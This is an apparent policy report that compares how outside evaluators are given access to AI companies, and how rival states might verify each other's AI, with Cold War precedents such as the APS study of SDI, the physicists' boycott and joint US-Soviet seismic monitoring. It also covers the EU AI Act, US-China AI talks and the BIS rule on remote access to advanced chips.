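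Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right about that, since an employee would not need approval to talk to a colleague.

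The terms differ enough to compare side by side:

| Outside experts | What they could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| APS group on SDI, 1985–87 | Classified information on beam weapons | Officials censored the text, with negotiation |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Records of one incident | OpenAI could cut any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most of what in-house risk assessors see | METR, apart from a few categories set in advance |
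| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Apollo, apart from confidential details and unconfirmed remarks by staff |

On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are better than the physicists' were, because Anthropic has given up the power to withhold an entire report. But the physicists had already finished their study when they fought over its text, while Anthropic's promise is recent, so there has been little time for METR to find something the company badly wants to keep private.

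### Access by law

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it.

The European Union has come closest to giving officials that kind of authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would have a legal right of access, but they would have to protect the company's trade secrets and would have no general right to publish what they find.

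Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they may see or to whom they should report. A company could probably satisfy the auditor clause with either Apollo's terms or METR's, although METR's reveal far more.

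Courts may provide another way to get secret information. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can force a company to hand over documents, but only those relevant to the case, and judges often seal commercial secrets.

### Who pays the critics

Critics of the voluntary system say that evaluators who rely on a company's money or hope to work for it will go easy on it. Anthropic, for example, chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded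 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models without charge. The APS study also received $400,000, from two foundations with no stake in SDI. METR's investigators could hardly have analyzed so much text without the free computing, but this arrangement let OpenAI, the company under investigation, decide how much analysis they could do.

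Hiring may limit evaluators' freedom to criticize AI companies more than grants do, because these companies are among their most likely future employers and pay far more than nonprofits. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", so the company at least recognizes the problem.

The usual reply is that Cold War experts were no more independent than today's AI evaluators. Many of the scientists in Benjamin Wilson's history represented weapons contractors, and a third of the APS group came from defense institutions. Yet the APS group published conclusions that the Pentagon disliked. METR has likewise criticized Anthropic, and Wijk and colleagues described behavior that embarrassed OpenAI. A good evaluator can clearly depend to some extent on the institution under review and still criticize it.

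The reply is weaker on how evaluators' topics are chosen. Officials controlled the physicists' access and censored their text, but the APS had set the questions and raised the money. OpenAI helped set the questions for the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover training or safeguards. Even if an evaluator reports honestly on everything in scope, the public may learn nothing about the topics left out.

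Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC reported Balesni's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. Long, by contrast, was punished by a government that did not employ him.

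### Refusing the money

In the mid-1980s, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a boycott of SDI. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, John Kogut, one of the organizers, later put the total at nearly 7,000.

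The boycott did not deprive the program of researchers. SDI's spokesman said its office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals early in 1986 and had money for only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). The program's chief scientist added that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. But the signers also wanted to influence Congress and the public. As the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, they could have turned down the money quietly.

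A telephone survey of 549 physicists suggests that the protest reflected the profession's views of SDI but exaggerated its opposition to research. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, though 77% favored basic laboratory work on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of missile defense, paid for the survey, but an outside polling firm conducted it using a random sample.

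In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nobody could say they worked in irrelevant fields, because their employers build AI. Most of the physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had known the program only from outside. But a professor could turn down SDI money and still draw a university salary, while an AI engineer has to resign to refuse the company's money.

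A closer precedent for the letter is one that circulated in 1986 among scientists at government and industrial laboratories. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They didn't ask anyone to refuse funding, because laboratory staff rarely controlled where their money came from and refusing it might have meant quitting. Six of the 14 sponsors had already retired from or left the institutions listed beside their names, and five had Nobel Prizes.

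Laboratory scientists who wanted to do more than sign could at least look for jobs at universities, where most of the leading physicists had taken the pledge. An AI employee who wants to leave and keep working on the same questions has few permanent university posts to apply for, and may well end up at a nonprofit that needs the former employer's permission to see anything new.

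## Contact with rival states' scientists and demand from governments

Outside evaluators may eventually persuade Americans that a company's model is safe, but Chinese officials have little reason to believe them. Cold War arms control researchers had the same problem with Soviet officials. They dealt with it partly through working contact with Soviet scientists, and an agency in Washington wanted their results.

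### Talking together and measuring together

Track-two dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from rival states, meant to inform official ones. The experts can try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to commit a government, but either government can ignore the proposals that result. In joint technical work, scientists from both states build or measure something together. Because both sides collect the data, neither has to rely on the other's account of it.

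From 1964, Paul Doty organized the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, a track-two dialogue. The Ford Foundation, under McGeorge Bundy, supported its meetings. As President Kennedy's adviser, Bundy had opposed informal contacts with Soviet scientists when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed them, but he was more comfortable with well-connected scientists like Doty.

The group's subjects included missile defense. At a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected American arguments for limiting it because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that saved lives. Between then and 1972, when his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American members of the group explained to influential Soviet scientists why such defenses might make war more likely. Soviet engineers had also found out how hard it was to build a defense that worked, so the conversations were probably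 only one of several reasons for the Soviet change of position.

The best-known joint technical work began in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The American government did not run the project. By July, American seismologists, many of them from the University of California, San Diego, were recording in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The partners eventually had three stations there and planned matching ones around the American test site in Nevada.

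The stations measured background noise, earthquakes, and chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons that the scientists set off for the purpose. They did not record Soviet nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing and, when it resumed in February 1987, required the scientists to switch off their instruments during each explosion. The ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than stations abroad could.

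The project put American instruments close to one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union, though it did not stop nuclear testing. After that it was harder to argue that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its territory. In 1988 the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at the test site itself. They then agreed on verification rules for two treaties from the 1970s that the United States had never ratified, and both treaties took effect in 1990. The scientists probably deserve only part of the credit, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, already wanted a test ban and had his own reasons for letting them in.

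### American and Chinese AI researchers

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants published proposals in September 2026, shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants to allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for different amounts of automation.

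Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, which also leave a technical question unanswered. If an AI agent attacked a rival's power grid and the country that owned the agent said over the hotline that the attack was an accident, the rival would want evidence. The owner would need records of its instructions to the agent, in a form the rival could believe. Engineers working on hashed records of AI computations have some of the skills for this, but a record of what an agent did may not show what its owner intended.

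Scientists from both countries have also signed joint statements about research. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for work on methods that would let states check each other's claims about AI safety. A larger meeting in Singapore the following April, with more than 100 people from 11 countries, led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Two of the eight planners came from Tsinghua, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the EU's AI Office and several government safety institutes.

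Song and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would gain from sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. These areas include risk evaluations and some verification mechanisms. The document also recommends secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without being able to steal it, which inspectors of a rival's data center would also need. But its glossary defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and it devotes a whole section to verification in that sense, which is a different problem from checking whether a rival government kept a promise.

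The contributors signed as individuals, and their list of priorities does not commit anyone to do the work. But it shows that Chinese and American researchers can agree in writing on what needs measuring.

No American and Chinese scientists are publicly known to have tested AI verification equipment together. Participants in the Berkeley workshop on verification judged that China has almost no community working on verification for treaties. They may have missed work that Chinese institutes keep secret or publish only in Chinese, but if they are right, American engineers have few people in China to test their devices with. China has nuclear scientists who have studied how to identify a warhead without revealing its design. Some of them could presumably learn to check data centers, as their American counterparts would also have to.

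American and Chinese nuclear laboratories have worked together before. In July 1998, they held a demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchanges broke down the next year, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Suspicion of spying could end a joint AI project just as quickly.

A first joint test could involve few secrets. Kimpson's experiment with power sensors used a single Nvidia H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under an export license, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the experiment on the same type of chip and try to hide training from the detector. The software for repeating an AI computation exactly has already worked on Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model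 whose weights anyone can download. The seismologists in Kazakhstan likewise started with noise and earthquakes, well before either government let the other measure a nuclear explosion.

### Agencies that need the results

A government customer is a body that needs research findings to negotiate, enforce a rule or make a decision. For Cold War arms control, the main customer was the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961. The law made the agency responsible for research and for preparing and managing negotiations, so it could commission a study and then use the findings in those negotiations.

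In 1967, as part of a program called Cloud Gap, the agency and the Defense Department tested whether inspectors could confirm that a country was destroying its nuclear warheads. Mock inspectors visited American facilities with different levels of access and tried to distinguish real warheads from fakes. They did better with more access, but they also saw more secret design information. No university could have run the test, since it needed real warheads, and negotiators learned from the result what they would be giving up if they asked for close inspections.

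The agency was never very powerful. After the first agreement on strategic weapons, President Nixon cut its budget by about a third and replaced many of its senior officials. It closed on 1 April 1999, and the State Department took over its work.

In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share national security policy on AI. In China, by contrast, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, according to The Straits Times. That gives Chinese diplomats a clear place to bring proposals, though it does not mean the department pays for technical research.

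Government testing bodies have more of the expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate advanced models, largely under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Both do research as well as use it, but neither was set up to enforce laws or negotiate treaties.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, fits the definition better. It supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its staff have to judge whether a developer has estimated its training compute properly and whether a test result is good enough to act on. A better method of compute accounting would help them immediately. However, they supervise companies rather than rival governments, and a company that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to cooperate that a foreign military does not.

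### Export control as a customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, already has to know where advanced chips are and who uses them. Until November 2026 its rules mostly concerned shipments. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

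A new rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this kind of rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

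"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. One calculates this figure for a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That agrees with the figure of about 750 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of that speed, 758 chips would need a little over six months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about twice as long with 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles at half the speed. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a leading model quickly. A data center of that size would also be far below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellites can reliably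 detect one.

Exporters have to find out who these customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. After delivery, the data center needs a license to start selling significant computing power to a restricted company.

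The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if someone files monthly reports listing the parties, destination, product and quantity. Over time these reports could give the government a partial register of chips in those countries, a small step toward the registry that Scher and Thiergart want for a treaty.

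All of this depends on what companies report in their filings. Restricted companies may still rent computing, but only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online. Officials would have trouble telling from a filing whether a customer ran a recommender system or trained a language model. Methods of classifying computing jobs and tests of a chip's location could help. The limit applies only to a single data center or to several that share work, so a company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for many other jobs.

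The bureau may not be a dependable customer either. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. It also notes that the bureau had advised that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to expand its powers. If a court decides that the bureau needed that bill to issue the rule, much of the demand for tools to monitor rented chips could disappear.

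### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. In its account, China was vaguer about institutions but said that AI must stay under human control.

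By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working. According to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters, the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the governments would use the coming talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they were or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar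 points out that the governments have not yet decided which decisions this covers or how much human involvement is enough.

| Step | Announced | Position after Shenzhen | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Statement of principle | None |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | September 2026 | Due to meet by November; unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted | None |
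| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Not operating in mid-November | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | Key terms undefined | No method announced |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | No details | No method announced |

Presidents Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

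An article in War on the Rocks (2026), written after the September meeting, argues that steps like these are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary arrangements that make rivals less likely to misread each other but don't limit what either side may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on ways to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies.

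This description fits the September agreements well. They set no limits for an inspector to check, which explains why they have created so little work for verification engineers. Such arrangements are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Still, War on the Rocks suggests that a country's departure from an expected practice can be an early warning.

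An incident channel may also fail when officials need it most. Chinese officials did not answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says such silences occur because nobody in the Chinese hierarchy wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. A fast-moving cyberattack by AI agents might be over by then.

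Sharing ways to test AI systems would do more for technical AI governance than any of the other plans. Evaluators from both countries would have to compare their methods and find out why their results differed. They could do that with published models, without agreeing to any limit on AI. But the exchange could also teach a rival how to make its models look safe, so each side would probably withhold some of its tests.

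### Tools first, or agreement first

Few governments want the most ambitious tools of technical AI governance, which would let rival states check on each other. Researchers and policy analysts disagree about whether to build them anyway.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress respond to the letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace AI development. They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want preparation to start now. If pacing becomes necessary, they want governments to define when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and then to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to wider use of existing AI. They argue that this would be impossible without preparation, including faster development of verification technology so that "mutually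 distrustful parties" can reach agreements.

Each of their recommendations is meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes a serious danger. Verification tools could meet that standard if they also help companies protect their models or prove to customers which model is running. Fist made a similar case in June with Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in an interview about the technology that treaties would need. CNAS listed the interview as *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026).

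The opposite view is that serious tools will come only when governments want an agreement. Until they do, nobody will pay for redesigned chips or let engineers practice in a sensitive data center. Designers would also have to guess what a treaty will limit and how much secrecy each side will give up. Governments themselves may not know how much they will give up. During negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States demanded to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union agreed in principle in 1987, American officials backed away from the demand because they did not want Soviet inspectors in some of their own facilities.

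The political conditions support this view. According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in new arms control agreements, and uncertainty about AI's military value makes them reluctant to accept limits. Better sensors would not make them more willing.

The history of seismology partly supports each view. The American government was already negotiating a test ban when it started Project Vela Uniform, so the demand came first. But seismologists then kept improving their instruments for decades without a complete ban. When Gorbachev let American scientists in in 1986, they could start measuring within about two months. They could not have gained access on their own, but without the earlier research they would have had much less to bring.

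For AI, this favors funding the cheap work early, such as building prototypes, trying to defeat them and running joint tests on ordinary chips. The failures of a demonstration network tap would be useful to negotiators even if the final design changed. Putting new security circuits into millions of chips would risk much more money on a guess about what a future treaty will require. But those circuits would take years to become common, and if a government waited for an agreement before ordering them, the agreement might no longer cover the dangerous models by the time the circuits were common.

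Export control could fund some of the tools sooner. American officials would value a reliable way to locate chips and identify the customers using them, even without an agreement with China. But they want the information to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and Beijing has opposed the November rule. The United States has reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers, according to The Tech Portal. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking features in its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Secret trackers are useful to customs investigators, but a treaty needs devices that the inspected country can take apart. If export-control agencies are the main customers for the next few years, engineers may get very good at building secret trackers while making treaty devices harder for China to accept.
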